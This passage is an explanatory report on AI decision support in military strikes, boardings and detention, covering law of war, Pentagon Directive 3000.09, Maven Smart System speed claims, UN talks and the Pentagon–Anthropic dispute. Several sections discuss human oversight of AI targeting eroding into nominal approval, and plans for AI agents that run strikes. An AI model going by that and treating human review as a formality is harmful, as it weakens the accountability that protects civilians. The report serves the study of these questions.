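# Human judgement and machine speed in decisions to strike, board and detain

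## What is being decided, and where does AI enter?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, identify people and objects that might be targets, and recommend actions. Much of this software is classed as AI decision-support systems, whose proposals a person accepts or rejects. Their main attraction is speed. In a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco in *Beyond Targeting* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, head of the US military command for the Middle East, wrote that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Three months later, Human Rights Watch objected in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that planning attacks at such speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. Part of the disagreement is about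 which kinds of facts a decision depends on. A computer can compare a thousand satellite images faster than any analyst, but it may take weeks of watching, or a conversation, to learn whether a man in a picture is a fighter or a fighter's relative, or what a boat carries below deck.

### The four decisions

A force that suspects someone and wants to do more than keep watching can kill, intercept, board or detain. Intercepting means finding and stopping a vessel, vehicle or person before any search. Boarding means going onto a vessel the force has stopped. Detaining here means holding someone without criminal charge because the force judges that person a threat, which is called security detention or internment.

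| Decision | Who decides | What they need to know | Usual time | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal strike | A commander with authority over that target; in a firefight, the crew or soldiers on the spot | That the target is lawful, and who else is near it | About three days for a planned air strike; sometimes minutes for a fleeting target | No |
| Interception | A ship's captain, patrol leader or checkpoint commander | Whether there is reason enough to stop this vessel, vehicle or person | Seconds at a checkpoint; often hours at sea | Mostly, if nobody opens fire |
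| Boarding | The captain or a higher headquarters, then the officer leading the team | Whose vessel it is, who is aboard and how they may react | Hours | Mostly, apart from delay, damage and any injuries |
| Security detention | The soldiers who make the capture, then a commander or review board | Who the person is, and what he or she would do if free | Minutes at capture; weeks or months at review | In part: release ends it, but the lost months stay lost |

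Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who write for a research centre at Georgetown University, trace the 72-hour timeline for planning US air strikes back to the Vietnam War. Much of that time goes on matching targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. Targets that turn up unexpectedly can go through a faster track, but it depends on a small number of aircraft on alert. So the time people have to decide varies even among strikes, and staff may study one building for days and another for minutes, depending on when somebody noticed it.

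Interception is usually the mildest of the four. It is most dangerous at a checkpoint, when a driver misreads the signal to stop and a soldier has seconds to guess whether the car holds a bomb or a family. There is generally more time at sea, because a ship or aircraft can follow a suspect vessel for a while. Boarding takes longer still and exposes the boarding team to attack, which is a real argument against it, but it lets the team see the cargo, the papers and the people.

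A decision to strike or board depends mostly on present facts, such as whether an object is a missile launcher or whether a ship has cocaine in its hold. But a board that reviews a prisoner's detention has to predict what the prisoner would do after release. If it wrongly keeps someone detained, it will probably never find out, because it can't observe how that person would have behaved if released.

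Interception can lead to boarding, boarding to evidence, and evidence to detention or an apology. At each stage, people can correct mistakes made at the previous one. A strike removes that chance because it kills the people who could have explained themselves and often destroys the cargo or documents that would have shown who they were.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from setting aims, through finding, checking and approving a target, to striking it and assessing the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides it into six phases, which can overlap or run out of order. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several countries' versions into four phases and identifies where AI is already in use.

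Targeting begins with the commander's guidance, which sets out what the operation is for, which targets matter most, what counts as identifying a target, and who may approve what. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for this phase is still more aspiration than reality, although computer-assisted war games may indirectly shape a commander's goals.

Target development comes next, and most of the argument about AI concerns this phase. Analysts study an enemy system, such as an air-defence network or an insurgency's finances, and look for the parts whose loss would hurt it most. A promising entity gets an electronic folder and, once the folder is good enough, a place on a list of candidates. A board then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and moves it to the list of valid targets. Schools, hospitals and religious sites belong on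 a separate no-strike list. Intelligence agencies can also vet a candidate if there is a high risk that analysts have misread what it is, or if it may have both civilian and military uses. This vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against doing it for every target because the agencies lack the capacity.

Software enters when data is gathered and analysed. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists satellite images, communications, audio signals and biometric data among the inputs to decision-support systems. A program can then nominate people whose movements and habits resemble those of people already under suspicion, and it can rank the nominations. The ranking affects which targets an analyst looks at first and which are never reviewed.

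The older way of working also has faults. Staffs have compiled the target list for US air strikes largely in spreadsheets and slides, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say are notoriously hard to keep consistent across headquarters. A mix-up between versions can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on friendly troops. A shared database would reduce that risk without needing to identify who is a fighter.

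In the third phase, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. Computers did much of this before the current wave of AI. Standard models predict how well a weapon will work from the target's size, shape and hardness and the angle at which the weapon falls. Blanchard and Bruun mention newer ideas, including a chatbot that a US start-up advertised for choosing munitions, and AI that maps critical infrastructure to improve the estimate of civilian harm. Under the 2018 doctrine, the decision cannot rest on a casualty estimate alone. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that over-reliance on such models may displace the contextual judgement that is supposed to accompany the estimate.

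The commander then approves a final list, and staff assign aircraft, sensors and crews to it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see this task as well suited to AI because it resembles the scheduling that parcel companies do. They found no existing system that manages the whole process for air operations, so their account of this phase is mostly a proposal.

In the fifth phase, the mission itself, forces find the target, fix its position, track it, choose how to attack, and attack. Software can help crews and analysts follow someone who moves. An Israeli system, reportedly named "Where's Daddy?", uses mobile-phone locations to alert its operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. Afterwards analysts assess the damage, and AI can help with that too. The Joint Chiefs warn that it may take days, weeks or months to tell whether the strike achieved its purpose.

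### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It operates only in the mission phase, whereas decision support can be used in nearly the whole cycle. Blanchard and Bruun also distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends heavily on whether its users can and do challenge its output.

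Neither kind of machine has to involve AI. Some definitions of an autonomous weapon include landmines, and armed forces have long had programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Those older programs follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that calling the software "support" presupposes that it helps.

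The US military classifies weapons by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* (2024), lays out three arrangements:

- With a human "in the loop", a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack.
- With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select and attack targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
- With the human "out of the loop", the weapon does both without further intervention.

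These labels sometimes describe a machine's setting more than the machine itself. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at the selected target without that decision. Other weapons can operate fully autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggested dropping the "loop" language for autonomous weapons, arguing that it falsely implies continuous oversight. The phrase "human in the loop" is even less informative for decision-support systems, which all have a human in the loop by definition, whether that person spends an hour on a recommendation or a few seconds.

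Governments have not settled the definitions either. A UN expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) contains provisional wording close to the American definition, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that there was still no internationally agreed definition. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A UN conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

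### Errors, contact and legitimacy

A false positive is a harmless person or object wrongly marked as a threat, such as a farmer digging a ditch whom an analyst or a program mistakes for someone burying a bomb. A false negative is a real threat that passes as harmless, such as a bomb-layer mistaken for a farmer. If the same system is set to flag people on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer bomb-layers but wrongly flag more farmers.

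The share of accusations that are right depends on the base rate, which is the share of real threats among all the people or objects examined. If one boat in a hundred off some coast carries drugs, the base rate is 1 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software examines 10,000 boats there and flags 90 per cent of the smugglers and 5 per cent of the innocent boats. It flags 90 of the 100 smugglers and 495 of the 9,900 innocent boats, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged boats are smuggling.

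In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real threats that the system detects and *f* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the base rate rises to 10 per cent, two in three of the same software's flags are correct. A human lookout with the same error rates would produce the same results, so this weakness is not specific to machines. The harm depends heavily on what the force does next. At the original base rate, boarding all 585 flagged boats would delay 495 innocent crews, and sinking the boats would kill those crews.

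Contact means dealing with the affected people in person, by questioning, searching or hearing them, or by boarding their boats. For example, a sailor lifts the hatch and finds fish. Contact is one way to tell the 90 boats from the 495, but it can fail because people lie, interpreters make mistakes and informers denounce their rivals.

Local legitimacy is the population's acceptance that a force has the right to act. People show it through cooperation, information and restraint, as when a villager tells a patrol where a bomb lies even though keeping quiet would be safer. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that even carefully applied force can sour public opinion and undermine efforts to gain or keep legitimacy. They also reprint a success story from the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. Before a strike there, US teams broadcast radio warnings, put up posters and met local leaders.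 After a gunship killed eight fighters, the teams returned with aid packages and medical help, which, by this account, won over the population. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from officers writing in a magazine for artillerymen, and they relied on informants and on reports from the same teams that had handed out the aid.

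## What do law and military doctrine ask of the person who decides?

The law sets different tests for a commander planning an air strike, a captain following a suspect boat and a board reviewing a prisoner's file. Some tests depend mostly on facts that better sensors or software could help to establish. Others require somebody to weigh things that have no common measure, such as the value of destroying a bridge against the lives of the people likely to be crossing it. Military doctrine, an armed force's official teaching on how to operate, adds further demands, so a lawful strike can still fall short of doctrine.

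### The legal tests

Three rules govern attacks in armed conflict. Their standard wording comes from a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the core of all three rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A bridge can therefore become a lawful target when a tank column needs it and stop being one a few days later. If there is doubt about a person, the attacker must presume that he or she is a civilian. The Pentagon disputed for years that this presumption was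 binding, then wrote a version of it into its law of war manual in 2023. These rules don't set a numerical threshold for certainty, so armed forces use a standard of positive identification, the degree of certainty they require that a person or object is a lawful target. The usual American formula is "reasonable certainty", which also has no numerical value.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Compliance depends on what the commander expected beforehand, regardless of how many people the attack actually kills.

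The rule of precautions covers preparation for an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, warn people if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so faster work can affect what the law requires. If software does in a minute what used to take a day, staff gain most of a day in which further checks are feasible. If they use that time to work on more targets instead, it isn't obvious that a shortage of time should excuse a missed check, since the headquarters created the shortage.

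Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him, given what he knew. By the same logic, a commander who follows a machine's wrong recommendation might have a defence, but only if it was reasonable to rely on the machine, which is hard to argue without some idea of how often the machine is wrong.

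Outside armed conflict, the much stricter police standard applies. Under UN principles from 1990, law-enforcement officers may shoot only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a similarly grave danger, and only if milder means will not work. They may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should also identify themselves and give a warning if there is time. Police therefore may not shoot a sleeping murderer, even though a soldier in an armed conflict may bomb a sleeping enemy fighter. Whether a killing is lawful can thus depend on whether the situation counts as an armed conflict, which gives a government that wants to use force a reason to say that it does.

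At sea, a warship has no general right to stop foreign vessels. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets it board one on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or to suspect that the vessel has no nationality or actually has the same nationality as the warship. Drug smuggling is not one of these grounds, so to board a suspected smuggler the captain normally needs the consent of the state whose flag the vessel flies. A 1988 drug treaty sets out how to ask for that consent, and some governments give it in advance. The boarding party checks the ship's papers first and searches the ship only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is due compensation.

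The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is the main text on detention without charge. An occupying power may intern a civilian only for "imperative reasons of security". The detainee can appeal, and a competent body must review the case periodically, if possible every six months. The treaties list no equivalent grounds for detention in conflicts between a state and an armed group, and governments fighting such groups have often borrowed the Convention's phrase.

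| Test | What someone has to find out | What someone has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What the object is, or what the person is doing | Whether its contribution is effective, or the person's part in the fighting is direct |
| Proportionality | How many civilians are probably nearby | Whether the expected harm is excessive for the advantage |
| Precautions | What other checks and weapons are available | Whether one more hour of watching is feasible |
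| Police use of lethal force | Whether the person is armed, and what he or she is doing | Whether the threat is imminent and nothing milder would stop it |
| Boarding a foreign vessel | Its flag and papers, and whether the flag state has agreed | Whether the grounds for suspicion are reasonable |
| Internment | Who the person is and what he or she has done | Whether the danger after release would be grave enough to require detention |

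Of these decisions, boarding depends most on fact. It also requires a value judgement, but the threshold is low and the boarding itself will soon test that judgement. Proportionality and internment depend more on value judgements. For example, software can estimate how many people sleep in a building, but no amount of data can settle how many of their deaths would be justified by destroying a radar station.

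The disputed case is distinction, which Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* also depends on context. A civilian who joins the fighting is a lawful target only while taking part, so someone has to interpret what that person is doing now, and matching phone records to known habits doesn't do that. The argument is persuasive for a man with a shovel beside a road, but much weaker for a missile launcher, which can be identified without knowing what its crew intend.

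### The American rule on human judgement

The Pentagon's main rule on this subject is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Selecting a particular formation of enemy tanks meets this requirement, but selecting a model of tank does not, so a missile that searches for any tank of a given model counts as autonomous.

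Most of the remaining requirements concern engineering and approval. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, break off, or request instructions from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

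The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "fielding" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not require that a person approve each target, and it sets no minimum time for thinking and no limit on how many attacks one operator may supervise. The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander might exercise all the judgement required by choosing when and where to switch the weapon on. According to Breaking Defense, an official pointed out when the 2023 version was released that the directive also bans no particular weapon.

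The directive is also limited in the kind of error it addresses. Its stated purpose is to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a commander mistakes a clinic for a barracks and orders a strike, and the missile hits that building, it has hit the intended target. Rules about how a weapon behaves after launch will not correct the commander's mistaken belief.

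Whether the directive covers decision support depends on where the software runs. The directive covers only weapon systems, which seems to exclude a program at headquarters that ranks buildings for a planning staff. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as alerting operators to possible targets, so much the same program inside a drone's control station could be covered. For now, the directive probably applies least to the software that shapes the most decisions. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, and accepts that this would need a new definition.

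Besides ordering an update of the directive, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required a yearly review for the first time and reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted from the memorandum by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the memorandum, the senator wrote to the defense secretary to ask what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in July. The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September, and no new text seems to have been made public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly. Until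 a new text is public, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rule.

### Doctrine for restraint

The US Army and Marine Corps published Field Manual 3-24, *Counterinsurgency*, in December 2006, when the war in Iraq was going badly. It treats the legitimacy of the local government as the main objective, and killing insurgents as one means among several. Its best-known passage is a list of paradoxes: sometimes the more force a unit uses, the less effective it is; sometimes doing nothing is the best reaction; and some of the best weapons do not shoot. The reasoning is that every use of force has effects nobody fully foresees, and more force means more chances of killing the wrong people, whose relatives may then take up arms. In the manual's example, an operation that kills five insurgents is counterproductive if the collateral damage leads fifty more to join.

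Another paradox is that the more a force protects itself, the less secure it may be. Troops who stay behind their walls lose touch with the people and leave the streets to the insurgents. They also stop hearing from residents, who can identify an enemy who wears no uniform. So the manual favours contact with the people, even at some risk to soldiers.

The manual still treats killing some extremists as necessary and overwhelming force as occasionally right. Its list of paradoxes relies heavily on the word "sometimes", which makes the maxims hard to refute. The paradoxes came from history and officers' experience, and how well field studies support them is a separate question. The Army replaced the manual with a new edition in 2014.

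British practice assigns the same concern to a policy adviser. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a legal adviser who tells the commander whether a strike would comply with international law ("could we") and a policy adviser who then addresses whether it should go ahead ("should we"). A lawful strike can anger a third party whose help a peace settlement will need, split a coalition, or lose the force the cooperation of a community it relies on for information. In Summers's hypothetical example, an enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths is in a compound in a crowded district. The identification is positive and the strike is legally viable, but someone still has to decide whether killing the commander is worth the harm it will do among the people nearby.

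Summers argues that no fixed rule answers the question "should we", because the answer depends on the politics of the moment. This makes it the harder of the two questions to automate. It is also the easier one to drop when a headquarters is in a hurry, since skipping it breaks no law. Summers thinks that Western forces cannot target at machine speed and also keep their present style of oversight. He proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements to leave to humans, and that they use the same technology to improve oversight as well as to speed up strikes.

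### Doctrine for speed

The opposing tradition owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that gets through the loop faster leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed. The idea spread from fighter pilots to ground forces, and the Marine Corps built part of its doctrine on it. Boyd thought orientation, making sense of what one sees, was the most important step, so in his version deciding quickly was no use to a side that had misread the situation.

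The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went much further. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the goal of an "AI-first" force and told officials to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of public release. He ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfectly aligned AI. One project was to develop AI agents to manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In September he added plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

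Much of this concerns how fast the military buys and fields equipment, not how fast a commander decides, though people do confuse the two. Targeting doctrine may also be changing. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language item from a Russian state outlet, relays Western press reports that the Joint Chiefs have revised their targeting doctrine. By that account, people still initiate action under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates it under human control. The item is second-hand and comes from an interested party, but it quotes a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs confirming that there was a revision.

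In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for a certificate at the Naval War College, US Navy commander Montgomery (2019) argued bluntly against waiting for a human to decide. Montgomery said that policy-makers who insisted on human judgement had made "outdated assumptions" about how much time there would be, and had trusted human judgement over machine performance without good reason. The paper opens with an invented scene in which a US destroyer near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea detects supersonic missiles less than five seconds from impact. Its Aegis defence system could have fired unaided, but the captain had set it to require an operator's permission because this was a peacetime patrol, and the ship is lost.

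The scene makes a good argument about missiles but a weaker one against the directive, which already exempts supervised defence of a crewed ship against incoming objects from senior review. In the story, the captain's setting and the Navy's peacetime habit of holding fire doomed the ship. Montgomery also recognises that the habit exists because an accidental launch in the same waters could look to China like an attack on its sovereignty. More broadly, the paper argues that a trusted machine could improve both self-defence and compliance with the law when time is short, partly because people misjudge under that pressure. That may well be right. In 1988 the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

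### Do the two doctrines conflict?

Naval missile defence doctrine and the counterinsurgency manual conflict less than their slogans suggest, because they mostly deal with different events. A missile seconds from impact carries nobody who could be questioned, and shooting it down won't make a village change sides. The manual covers neighbourhoods where a unit will still be patrolling next month. It also treats speed as an advantage, stating that the side that learns and adapts faster usually wins.

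Under General Stanley McChrystal, American special operations raids in Iraq rose from fewer than twenty a month in 2004 to about 300 a month two years later. This was largely because the teams questioned the people they captured, read their papers and phones, and went out again the same night on what they had learned. Bombing each house would have been quicker than raiding it, but would have destroyed the material that led to the next raid. The number of raids doesn't show whether they won over the people living there.

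The conflict arises in practice when one force has to do both jobs. Montgomery's destroyer can go from peaceful patrol to combat within seconds, so its crew train to trust human judgement on patrol and the machine in combat. Armies face the same problem over months. The troops who raced to Baghdad in 2003 were soon running checkpoints there, with habits they had formed during the advance. Restraint matters in wars between states as well as in small wars. Two of the three harmful consequences Summers lists concern allies and third parties, and those matter as much in either kind of war.

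Cases are better divided by who sets the deadline than by the type of war. In a missile attack or an ambush, the enemy sets it, and a slow decision is a bad one. When analysts have watched a compound for a fortnight, the headquarters usually sets the deadline itself and could often change it. The doctrine of speed is strongest in the first kind of case, which is where most of its prestige comes from. It is much less useful in the second, unless the target is about to move.

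### The UN talks and the Anthropic dispute

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have never agreed on what the human must do. The United States prefers "appropriate" human judgement, while many other countries want "meaningful" human control. By August 2026 a group of experts had a draft set of elements for a future agreement. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) thought the draft captured much of the common ground but that a binding treaty would need several important additions.

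Before the review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules for these weapons. The conference instead ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It left open whether any new rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision, and Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Some observers now favour a separate process. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions took that route and secured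 treaties, but Russia and the United States did not join them.

A treaty might not cover decision-support software in any case. The working description from the talks, quoted by Villar, covers only autonomous weapons, so it excludes software that only makes recommendations.

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disputed the same boundary. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The January strategy had required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and Hegseth demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused in February 2026. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, though it did not rule out such weapons for good. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies already set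 the limits, and that a supplier should not add more. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon's position has some merit, since few people would want a software firm to hold a veto over national defence. But the policies it cited don't forbid fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite them by itself. The known wartime use of Claude was also within Anthropic's limits. In the war with Iran, Summers writes, Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, and helped generate and rank targets for people to approve.

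Villar objects to that arrangement. A red line at full autonomy implies that the person who authorises a strike is the main safeguard. But if a program has already turned scattered data into a finished target profile, the approver sees a conclusion without the context that gave the data meaning, and the approval becomes a "nominal input". On this view, decision support can undermine human judgement as thoroughly as an autonomous weapon does, while seeming more acceptable. Villar accepts systems that present the information and leave the person to interpret it, and doesn't want decision support banned.

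Villar overstates the case by claiming flatly that AI cannot infer context. The paper cites no test of this, and models now process reports and transcripts in addition to matching patterns. The problem also predates AI, because a human analyst's target folder gives the commander a conclusion with most of the context removed. The narrower point is sound. An approver adds safety only with enough time, access to the underlying evidence and real freedom to refuse, and neither the directive nor Anthropic's red line guarantees these to someone working through a ranked list. How people behave in that position has to be tested by experiment.

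## How much time does AI save in targeting, and what is that time worth?

Much of the work in targeting is gathering data. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to bring AI to combat units. He has said, in a remark quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, that before such software analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is one person's recollection of a problem his own programme set out to fix, but it shows how software could save a lot of time without rushing anyone's judgement. If software eliminated all the gathering time, the job would go about 33 times faster and analysts would have as much time for analysis as before, but any further saving would have to cut into that time.

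### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is the main software platform to come out of Project Maven. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, soon took over as the main contractor. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

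CSIS and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe the software in enough detail to follow a target through it:

1. The system puts drone video, radar and satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult such sources on separate machines, sometimes from printouts.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target.
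3. An analyst accepts or rejects the label.
4. The program lists the aircraft and weapons that could reach the target and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The request goes up the chain of command on the same system. After approval, a user can send the order, watch the strike on video and store the damage assessment.

Most of the time AI saves probably comes from gathering data, matching weapons to targets and passing requests along. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Searching images automatically also helps, because forces collect far more of them than people can look at. One satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that an analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images.

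Speed is hardest to judge at the analyst's check. CSIS calls this check quick and straightforward and says the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support that. A glance may be enough to confirm that a yellow box contains a truck, but it won't establish who owns the truck or what is in the back.

Language models came later. Claude, which the Pentagon was still using in Maven during the Iran war, lets analysts ask questions in plain English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster. On Cukor's figures, that would mean the analysis also took less time, but both sets of numbers are too imprecise to prove it.

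### Where the speed claims come from

The most quoted comparison comes from Probasco's study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war with the support of more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. Because the military was using the system in operations, the team deliberately left out details of how units apply it, so a reader can't tell whether "performance" included mistakes about what the targets were. The exercises also ended with live fire at practice targets, where no civilians were at risk.

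A later figure is more modest. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the corps, said Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Economist. The two figures don't contradict each other, because running a cell for urgent targets and planning a whole war are different jobs. A tenfold saving is the safer guess for a large headquarters.

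The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 shows a hundredfold saving in staff for equal performance, but that doesn't mean each target took a hundredth of the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) nevertheless cites Probasco for the claim that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Army leaders also wanted more speed. Their goal was for firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 had to do that alone, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

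The other famous number, 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran (28 February 2026), is a count of targets struck. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself). Some later accounts, including The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, give 1,000 as the number that the software proposed. But the Washington Post had reported that Maven suggested "hundreds" of targets, and an earlier item in The Decoder repeated that figure. The share of the struck targets that began as a machine's suggestion is unknown.

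CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It is hard to credit that increase to software alone. American and British forces launched about 500 cruise missiles and hundreds of air strikes on one day in March 2003. The number of targets a force can hit depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles it has in range. Caine also said that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets.

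The later weeks are better evidence for Maven, because by then analysts had to find new targets while the war went on. Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day. Few headquarters could sustain that pace with spreadsheets. But the pace was highest on the day planners had spent longest preparing for, which suggests that preparation mattered at least as much as speed.

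### The Air Force's timed experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas that compared planning with and without AI tools. It called the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Staff decisions in a wargame | Baseline | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people alone |
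| DASH-2 | Choosing weapons for targets already identified | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on a par with people |
| DASH-3 | Problems across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% of plans usable from the best tool, 48% from people |

The sevenfold figure for DASH-1 comes from the Air Force itself, as reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

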